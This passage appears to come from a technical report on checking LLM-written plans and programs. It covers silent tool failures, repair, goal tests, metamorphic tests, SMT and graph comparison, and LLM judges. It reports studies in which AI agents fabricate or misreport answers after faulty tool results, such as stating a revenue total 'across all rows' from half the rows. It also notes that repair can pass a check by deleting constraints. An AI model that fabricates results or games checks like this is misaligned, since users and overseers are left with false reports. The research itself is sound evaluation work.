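The effect of repair on the reliability of a pass follows from the earlier formula. Let s be the share of plans that pass without repair, and r the chance that one of those is correct. Suppose repair makes all the other plans pass too, and a share h of them turn out to be correct. The chance that a passing plan is correct is then

s × r + (1 − s) × h

The share of passing plans that are correct is a weighted average of r, the share among plans that passed without help, and h, the share among plans that passed after repair. Repair therefore makes a pass more reliable only if h is greater than r.

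In the earlier example, 680 of 1,000 plans pass and 380 of those are correct, so r is 56%. Repairing the other 320 could have very different results:

| Share of repaired plans that are correct (h) | Correct plans | Wrong plans that pass | Chance that a passing plan is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 380 | 300 | 56% |
| 20% | 444 | 556 | 44% |
| 80% | 636 | 364 | 64% |

Repair increases the number of correct plans in both cases, but with h at 20%, it adds four wrong plans for every correct one. That might be acceptable for a search that can be repeated freely, but not for issuing refunds.

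The share h is high when the planner's errors are mostly formal, as they seem to have been for the two Qwen models that at first returned no program. It can also be high when the error messages contain the person's requirements, as many of Dai and colleagues' reports did. It is low when the planner has misunderstood the request, or when the easiest way to satisfy the check is to delete a step or a constraint.

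The pass rate cannot distinguish these cases because it is 100% in both rows with repair. To estimate h, a developer has to compare a sample of repaired plans with the original requests. Comparing each repaired plan with the version before repair can also reveal requirements that the planner dropped during repair.

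## What if a tool returns a wrong result without an error?

Suppose the planner writes the kettle program correctly, with `min` instead of `max`, but the order service returns one item per page and doesn't indicate that there is a second page. `get_items(118)` then returns only k2, so `min` selects k2 and the shop refunds the more expensive kettle. The program finishes without an error, and every call fits its signature. A checker that simulated the plan on the shop's full records would have predicted a refund of k1.

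When a tool returns a wrong result without an error, the plan's logic is sound, so no check of the plan could find the fault. Running the plan would reveal it only if the tool reported the failure. In an invented example, tool faults spoil 100 of 1,000 runs. If the tools report 90 of those faults, 910 runs finish without an error and 10 of them (1.1%) are spoiled. If the tools report only 20, 980 runs finish without an error and 80 of them (8.2%) are spoiled, only slightly below the 10% for all runs.

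### Signalled and silent failures

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, distinguish two kinds of failure by the status returned with the result. A signalled failure, such as a timeout or server error, has an error status. An unsignalled, or silent, failure has a success status, but the content is empty, partial, out of date or wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024) had already argued that most tool failures are silent and that most methods wrongly assume failures are explicitly signalled.

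A signature check compares the returned value with the tool's output schema. For `get_items`, the schema requires a list of items, each with an identifier and a numeric price. A list that is missing one kettle or has last week's prices still fits this schema. So does an empty list, which would be correct for an order with no items.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a faulty tool that returns `refund_status=tuna`. A more detailed schema that listed the allowed statuses would catch this error, but it would accept "paid" for a refund that is still pending.

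Rules learned from past responses can catch more of these wrong results. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used software to derive rules such as "this number is always positive" from normal runs. In one test, these rules flagged 79.6% of the silent faults the researchers had introduced and 1.39% of normal results. An earlier detector that used only schemas flagged 55% of faults, with an 18% false-alarm rate.

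Such rules catch a wrong value only if it looks odd. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested learned rules on a catalogue that returned wrong counts of matching records. The rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one. A wrong count is a plausible whole number, so detecting the error requires further queries to the same tool.

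### How often do agents notice a wrong value?

An agent that reads each result before choosing its next call could notice faults that a schema misses. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on 24 multi-step tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL. Software placed between the agent and its tools caused at most one fault per run. Three types of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected argument name. In the fourth type, the call succeeded, but the software altered the result before the agent saw it. It might change a number by 20% to 60%, drop an item from a list or replace a field.

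Six models, all now old, made 1,920 runs, 384 of them without a fault. Kraishan excluded 226 runs in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool. Another language model then read what the agent wrote after the result and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which runs contained a fault.

| What the tool returned | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
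|---|---|---|
| An error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row gives the rate of false alarms. If agents raise false alarms just as often when a value is wrong, some of the 58.8% were detected by chance. On that assumption, agents actually noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the errors. The judge's verdicts are also imperfect. They matched Kraishan's in 85.9% of the 92 runs that both labelled, and the judge counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

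A test of the final state would have missed most of this problem. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and runs with a changed value matched a fault-free run almost as often (60.4%). The fault altered only what the agent read, so the agent could leave the database in the right state and still tell the user something false.

Kraishan also added a line to two models' prompts asking them to check each result, but their detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. A short warning had helped in *Tools Fail*, but there the models only had to judge a single output, without also carrying out a longer task.

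Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found that newer models did much worse when a tool returned a wrong result than when it returned an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all the tools worked, 49% when the first call to one tool returned an error, and 6% when that call returned a wrong result instead. A prompt that warned about failures raised that 6% to 28%. The warning may have helped more here because some of these silent failures are easy to recognise, such as a negative stock count.

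### A revenue total from half the rows

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined agents' final answers to users. They wrote 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and gave the agents eight tools. They introduced nine types of fault, but every task could still be solved another way. They ran four agents a total of 2,100 times with a planned fault, and used a language model to compare the final answers with the known correct answers. An answer counted as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

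In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000 dollars, when the true total was 48,750. "Fabrication" is a strong word for this, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received. But a reader of the agent's report can't tell that half the rows are missing.

The share of fabricated answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in ability did not fully explain this range. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost as many tasks correctly as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%) but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

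How often agents fabricated answers depended more on the type of fault than on the model. They did so in 38.3% of runs with partial data, 15.3% of runs where the system denied permission and 6.1% of runs with a locked database. The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

To isolate the effect of the content, Kaynar and colleagues changed only the result of the faulty call. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. In 91% of runs with partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, so they rarely treated the result as suspect.

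Checking the final answer didn't solve this problem. One program looked for the reported values in the tools' outputs and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. The $32,000 total passes such a check because it matches those rows. With the program in place, the fabrication rate on partial data was 40.7%, no better than before. Telling agents never to invent values reduced the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data either.

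Written reasoning reduced fabrication, which rose to 25.6% when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning before they acted. But in Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared different models.

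### When the result contains no answer at all

Sethi and colleagues studied a simpler case, in which the tool never returns a usable value and the agent has no other source. Their 1,024 requests ask for facts from fictional internal systems, such as an account balance. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old. It had to call the tool, and every call for a given request returned the same unusable result.

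A response counted as dishonest if it asserted a value without a warning, repeated a garbled value as if it were the answer, or gave a false reason for refusing. The table covers the 688 requests that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
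| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The overall rate was 14.1%, or 18.8% for the silent failures alone. As in the revenue study, clear errors led to fewer false answers. But incomplete results produced the fewest false answers among the silent failures here, whereas they produced the most in the revenue study. This is probably because the cut-off response visibly lacks the value the user asked for, while half a table still contains enough numbers to calculate a total.

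Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by telling the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The status line gives the model an explicit way to report a failure it can detect. It would probably help much less with the revenue total, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows would write "OK".

### Silent failures in real scientific tools

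All the faults in these experiments were artificial. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for failures that already existed in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. When an agent uses one of these tools to query a database, a small program called a wrapper turns the agent's call into a request to the database's API (application programming interface), the part of the service that other software can query.

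They drew 63 databases and other resources at random. A language model compared the documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers to propose possible failures, and the researchers then concentrated on 15 resources. The paper describes these 15 both as randomly selected and as chosen for having documented candidate failures. Two of the researchers reviewed and repeated 198 test cases and confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. Examples include:

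- EMDB, a database of structures from electron microscopy, holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent may present those as the full set.
- The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, returns measures of each genome's quality. The wrapper drops them, so the agent can't tell a good genome record from a poor one.
- For clinical trials without published results, the wrapper for ClinicalTrials.gov returns a success status and an empty list of outcomes. It leaves out the website's notice that no results have been posted.

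A planner can't avoid these failures by writing a better call to the same tool. In the BV-BRC case, it can choose the right tool and arguments and still not receive the quality measures. A developer who blames the planner would retrain or replace a model when the wrapper needs fixing.

Agents caused some of the failures. One got an empty result because it searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct term was "FDAAA 801". An agent can also make a tool's limitation worse by describing partial results as complete.

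The 91 failures include more than wrong results. Some are website features that the API lacks, which limit what an agent can do but don't give it false information. The proportion, 91 out of 198 (46%), also doesn't measure how often the tools fail, because the researchers wrote the test cases to target suspected failures. They warn that the proportions are not representative.

### Real tools that ignore part of a request

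Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs and found that 11 had at least one silent fault. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The caller was partly at fault, but the API reported success.

A signature check on the call can prevent this kind of failure. When seven open models worked from documentation with one wrong filter name, they reported a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Checking every parameter name against the API's published list reduced this to 21.0%. When the documentation gave the right name but the wrong date format, every answer was wrong despite the check.

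How well a schema protects against silent failures depends on how many rules it contains. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors, excluding from its count those the services interpreted correctly. When the schema stated a rule in a form that software could check, all 111 invalid requests produced an error, but when only the written description stated the rule, 44 of 61 failed silently. For example, a search for people with the seniority `vp` found 28,417, while `vice_president` found none, and both searches returned a success status.

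A validator placed in front of the vendors' services produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of checking than for the vendors' honesty. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the validator. In a separate public collection of API descriptions, they found that only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check.

### What is the failure rate in deployed systems?

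Experiments with injected faults estimate how often an agent that receives a wrong result uses it. Even strong models can do so very often. In Dip and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.6% of questions correctly without a fault but reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault. The researchers did not measure how often the injected faults occur in real APIs, and some, such as a count that is always one too high, may be rare.

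The studies of real tools show that silent faults exist, but the researchers chose requests that were likely to expose them. Neither kind of study measures how often silent faults occur in ordinary calls. Among tasks with ten independent calls, about 1% would contain at least one silent fault if the rate were one call in 1,000, and about 40% would if it were one in 20.

Silent failures don't appear in error logs, but a developer could estimate how often they happen by comparing the results of a random sample of ordinary calls with an independent source. User reports are a poor substitute because they miss the failures that nobody notices. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a production system in which a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures that were eventually noticed.

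## Which further checks come closer to certifying the answer?

To catch the `max` in the kettle program, a check needs information about what the customer asked for. This can come from a written goal, a rule about how the result should change when the prices change, a reference solution, or a language model that reads the request. All of these take more work than a signature check and can still be wrong.

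### Testing the final state against a written goal

The most direct check compares the plan's final state with a written goal, as VAL does. It catches the wrong refund in the kettle plan, and it also catches missing steps and wrong amounts if the goal mentions them.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured how much this test helps when a benchmark supplies the goal. GPT-4, now an old model, solved 40 of 100 block-stacking problems on its first attempt. It solved 72 when it could generate up to 25 plans per problem and VAL picked out a valid one. When GPT-4 instead received the first error VAL found in each failed plan, it solved 87 within 15 rounds.

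In real use, somebody has to write the goal. Instead of naming k1, it can follow the wording of the request:

*The plan refunds exactly one item in the order. That item is a kettle, no other kettle in the order costs less, and the customer receives its full price.*

Software can evaluate a formal version of this goal on any order. It rejects a refund of k2 and a refund of one pound for k1. If both kettles cost the same, it accepts a refund of either one, even though the planner should have asked which to refund. A shop's staff could write such goals for common requests, so that a language model only has to choose one and fill in the order number.

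If a language model also writes the goal, the goal needs to be checked against the request. *Planetarium* compares it with a reference goal, but a new request has no such reference. The shop could show the customer a plain-language version of the goal and wait for confirmation. A developer could also test the goal on invented final states that should clearly pass or fail. For example, the goal is wrong if it is met when the shop has refunded both kettles. These tests expose swapped prices, but not a requirement that nobody thought to test.

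### Changing an input to see whether the result responds

Behavioural tests need less than a full goal. They change a number in the problem and check whether the result responds as it should. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoop*, use them to find parts that are missing from optimisation programs:

1. A language model lists the constraints, costs and revenues in the problem description, with the number that governs each one.
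2. Software changes one of these numbers drastically. For example, it multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100.
3. The solver runs again, and the software calculates r = |z′ − z*| / |z*|, where z* is the original best value and z′ the new one.
4. If r is below 5%, the constraint or cost is probably missing, and the model tries to repair the program. If r is above 30%, or no solution exists any more, the part counts as present. The software logs anything in between without acting on it.

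In the delivery example, cutting each van's capacity to a thousandth should make the plan impossible or much more expensive. If the cost doesn't change, the program probably ignores the capacity limit.

Lian and colleagues tested the system on the 190 retail problems mentioned earlier, each with 10 to 30 interacting constraints. The full system raised the share of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs that were feasible from 91.1% to 97.4%, and the share that were correct from 0.5% to 5.8%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share that were correct rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. All of Claude's programs now produced a solution, but more than two-thirds of them were wrong.

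The breakdown in *ReLoop* shows that Claude's gain came from a prompt that made the model write out the mathematics before the code. Accuracy reached 31.1% with that prompt, and the behavioural tests, which Peran and colleagues credit for the gain, added nothing. According to Lian and colleagues, most of the remaining programs broke the problem down in a wrong but consistent way, so they responded plausibly to every change.

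The tests did help on 203 simpler problems, where wrong programs were more often missing just one constraint. They raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 programs and breaking two. The full system adds about three times the original number of tokens.

A threshold can also reject correct programs. If a warehouse has room for 100,000 boxes but its supplier can deliver only 50, cutting the capacity to a thousandth still leaves room for 100. The best plan stays the same, so the test reports the capacity limit as missing. Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that any threshold above zero will reject some correct programs and that a threshold of zero rejects nothing. Their version of the *ReLoop* rule flagged 54.9% of 326 correct models.

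### Tests that a correct program cannot fail

Li and Hai replace the threshold with relations that every correct program must satisfy. Each number in the description needs a label for its role, such as capacity, requirement or cost. The tests then include these rules:

- Raising a capacity can't make the best result worse.
- If the aim is to minimise costs, making one activity extremely expensive must have the same effect as forbidding it, as long as the plan can do without it.
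- Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products must leave the best value unchanged.

If the labels are right, a failed test proves that the program is wrong. The tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. Li and Hai then introduced 6,947 single errors into these models and ran tests derived with and without a reference formulation.

| Error | Detected with a reference | Detected without one |
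|---|---|---|
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Constraint is missing | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number is ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| All errors, including some harmless ones | 44.5% | 29.2% |

Without a reference, the tests must come from the program, so no test covers a constraint that the program dropped. This gap is serious because dropped constraints caused the largest share of failures in the combinatorial problems described earlier.

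With a reference, the tests also catch some errors that comparing final values misses. They flagged 40.4% of the 1,321 faulty models that still gave the right value.

A full set of tests takes about 25 solver runs and 14 milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker when a language model assigns the labels. In one experiment, the tests flagged 155 of 562 programs that gave the right value. Li and Hai reviewed all 155 and traced 76.8% to wrong labels. In the other 23.2%, the program was faulty.

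In the kettle example, a tester can change the prices in a copy of the order. If k2's price drops to 4.50 pounds, the `max` program switches to k1, so it passes a test that only checks whether the result responds to a price change. A test that also checks the direction of the response catches the error. If k2's price rises to 60 pounds, above every other price, the plan should choose a different kettle, but the program still chooses k2. To write this second test, the tester has to specify that the customer prefers the lower price, which is what "cheaper" means.

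For programs that coordinate their decisions, *OptiLoop* (2026) checks which way four shared decisions move when prices change. A program fails if most of them move the wrong way.

### Comparing whole descriptions

A wrong program can still produce a matching final answer, as with the trader's "at most two" rule. Peran and colleagues cite a case in which a model reached the right value with only half the required constraints.

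*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of two programs without solving either. It represents each program as a graph with a node for every decision and every constraint. A line connects each decision to each constraint that involves it, and is labelled with the number that multiplies the decision in that constraint. In the trader's graph, three stall nodes connect to one constraint node, which is labelled "= 2" in the correct program and "≤ 2" in the faulty one, so the graphs differ.

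Larger graphs need a systematic comparison, because the same program can list its decisions in a different order. *ORGEval* uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. Each node starts with a colour based on its label. In each round, it gets a new colour based on its current colour, its neighbours' colours and the numbers on the connecting lines. Once the grouping of nodes by colour stops changing, the software counts the nodes of each colour in both graphs. Different counts prove that the programs differ. Equal counts usually mean that they match, but some different graphs with repeated parts also have equal counts. Wang and colleagues prove that the test is reliable if the repeated parts are separate from one another and no colour occurs twice within a part. All the reference programs in their benchmark meet this condition.

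For every program, *ORGEval* gave the same verdict on all five random sets of data. Comparing final values, by contrast, was impossible for more than 60% of the programs because the random data made the problems infeasible, and 5.89% of the remaining comparisons gave inconsistent verdicts. *ORGEval* took 32 seconds on average for 25 problems that no solver has solved.

*ORGEval* needs a reference program, so it is more useful for benchmarks than for new requests. It can also reject a program that means the same as the reference. If a program replaces "exactly two" with "at most two" and "at least two", its graph has an extra constraint node and *ORGEval* rejects it.

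Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, avoid both problems by comparing the mathematics that a language model wrote with the code it wrote for the same task. They use an SMT solver, which determines whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. If A is the set of decisions that the mathematics allows and B the set that the code allows, the solver looks for a member of

A and not B, or B and not A

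If the mathematics requires opening exactly two stalls and the code allows at most two, the solver finds a decision that only the code allows, such as opening just the first stall. If the solver proves that no decision satisfies only one of the two descriptions, they allow exactly the same decisions. A further search checks whether they also rank those decisions in the same order. The system handles only linear formulas. It decided 94.6% of 3,034 problems within ten seconds each, but only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

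Six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model, attempted every problem. The mathematics and the code agreed in 7,867 attempts and disagreed in 1,905. Most of the other 8,432 attempts lacked usable code or mathematics. When the two agreed, the answer was right only 58% of the time, because a model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in both.

Zhang and colleagues then repaired the outputs, mostly by rebuilding one description from the other. This raised the number of agreeing pairs to 16,053, and the number of those that had the right answer rose from 4,588 to 7,308. But the share of agreeing pairs that had the right answer fell to 46%, because a program rebuilt from wrong mathematics contains the same error.

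To catch shared errors, the system can also test both descriptions against requirements taken from the request, with each requirement linked to the words that support it. If the system can't translate a sentence, it marks that sentence's requirement as undecided instead of passed.

For the kettle plan, an SMT solver could search for an order for which the program's final state violates the written goal. It would find one immediately for `max`, and would also find one for `items[0]`, which is right for order 118 only by chance.

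### Asking a language model to judge

A language model that checks a program against the request needs no formal goal. It might detect `max`, a missing receipt or a wrong order number without a separate rule for each. Early results were poor. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong block-stacking plans (18.6%) and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones (15.5%). When Stechly and colleagues disguised the same kind of problem with unfamiliar names, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans.

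Judging action descriptions was also difficult. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, had people and a language model look for errors in PDDL actions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was 0.10, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Newer models do much better on simple plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 translated each plan into a formal model of its states and wrote the goal as a formula. A model checker then decided whether the plan was valid by searching the possible sequences of states for one that violated the formula. This method achieved an F1 score of 96.3%, which combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that were accepted.

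The score leaves out the 6.87% of plans for which the translation failed. If those count as errors, the method was right about 89% of the time. GPT-5 did better when it judged the plans directly, without the model checker. Its F1 score was 99.65%, it gave a verdict on every plan, and it took about a third of the time. The model checker can only prove things about the translation, and Ramani and colleagues found translations that passed but did not fully reflect the original plan's intent. The task was also easy in one respect, because every description stated the goal and the judge only had to decide whether the plan was valid.

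Judging optimisation programs is harder. Li and Hai compared several methods on 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones.

| Method | Faulty models flagged | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that a correct program cannot fail | 47.7% | 0% |
| Threshold rule from *ReLoop* | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash as judge | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

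Most of the DeepSeek judge's false alarms were criticisms of a model for allowing fractions where the reference also allows them. Some of these may be fair criticisms of the reference.

After excluding 24 models whose errors were harmless or undetectable by the tests, 108 faulty models remained. The judge and the tests together flagged 106 of them, only one of which the judge had missed. The main benefit of adding the tests was certainty, since they supplied proof for 62 of the judge's flags.

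False alarms do more damage when they trigger repairs. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) has a language model examine a program's structure and its solution, and reports that this improves accuracy by about 20% over ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged 86.9% of the pairs in which mathematics and code disagreed, but also 58.2% of those in which they agreed. Some of the 4,576 flags on agreeing pairs may be justified, because 3,279 of these pairs gave a wrong answer, but at least 1,297 of the flags must have fallen on pairs with the right answer. Repairs based on the model's feedback raised the number of right answers from 4,931 to 7,070 but made 511 right answers wrong.

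On the same pairs, *ReLoop* flagged 9.5% of the disagreements and 0.4% of the agreements. The latter rate is far below the 54.9% false-alarm rate that Li and Hai measured for its threshold rule. Part of the difference may be because Li and Hai gave the rule exact information about where the program uses each number, while the original system relies on a language model to find the constraints to test.

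### Checks for each subtask and learned graph verifiers

In VeriMAP, the system from *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner writes pass criteria for each subtask, either as Python code or in plain language. For the second line of the kettle program, it could write:

```
assert chosen.price == min(item.price for item in items)
```

This check stops the program before the refund if the planner wrote `max` by mistake. But if the planner misunderstood the request, it will probably write `max` in the check as well. A developer can reduce this risk by having another model write the checks from the request without seeing the plan, though this takes another model call. Such checks can also be too strict and reject correct work.

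A learned graph verifier is a neural network that scores a plan's graph of steps and dependencies. Developers can train one on correct plans and on damaged copies of them, made for example by removing a step or swapping a tool. It can then flag an unusual plan, such as one that issues a refund without a lookup, even if nobody has written a rule against it. Scoring a graph takes very little computation, but a low score doesn't prove that the plan is wrong, because an unusual plan may be correct.

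The kettle program fetches the items, chooses one and refunds it, and its graph is the same whether it chooses with `min` or `max`. The verifier can tell the two versions apart only if the node for the second step includes the selection rule and the network also receives the request. Many such networks pass information between neighbouring nodes, much as the colouring in *ORGEval* does, so they can also fail to distinguish some graphs with repeated parts.

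### Comparing predicted and observed states

The last kind of check runs during execution. The precondition loop described earlier predicts the state after every step, so the executor can read the real records after each call and stop if they differ from the prediction. In the table, the prediction for `get_items` comes from a separate copy of the shop's records.

| What goes wrong | Predicted | Observed | When the comparison detects it |
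|---|---|---|---|
| The order service returns only k2 | two kettles | one kettle | before the refund |
| Staff have already refunded k2 | k2 not refunded | k2 refunded | before the refund, if the executor reads the record again |
| The refund adds a delivery charge | no charge | a charge | after the refund |
| The planner wrote `max` | k2 refunded | k2 refunded | never |

This check catches some of the silent tool failures described in the previous section. It can't detect that the plan itself is wrong, because a wrong plan can still run as predicted. Its reliability also depends on where the prediction comes from. If the checker had used the same faulty order service to make its prediction, it would have expected one kettle and found one, and the check would have passed.

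The comparison requires at least one extra read per step, and its usefulness depends on which records it covers. If the executor compares only whether each item has been refunded, it misses the delivery charge. If it compares every record in the shop, it stops whenever another customer places an order. Comparing all the fields of order 118 avoids both problems but would miss a side effect on a different order.
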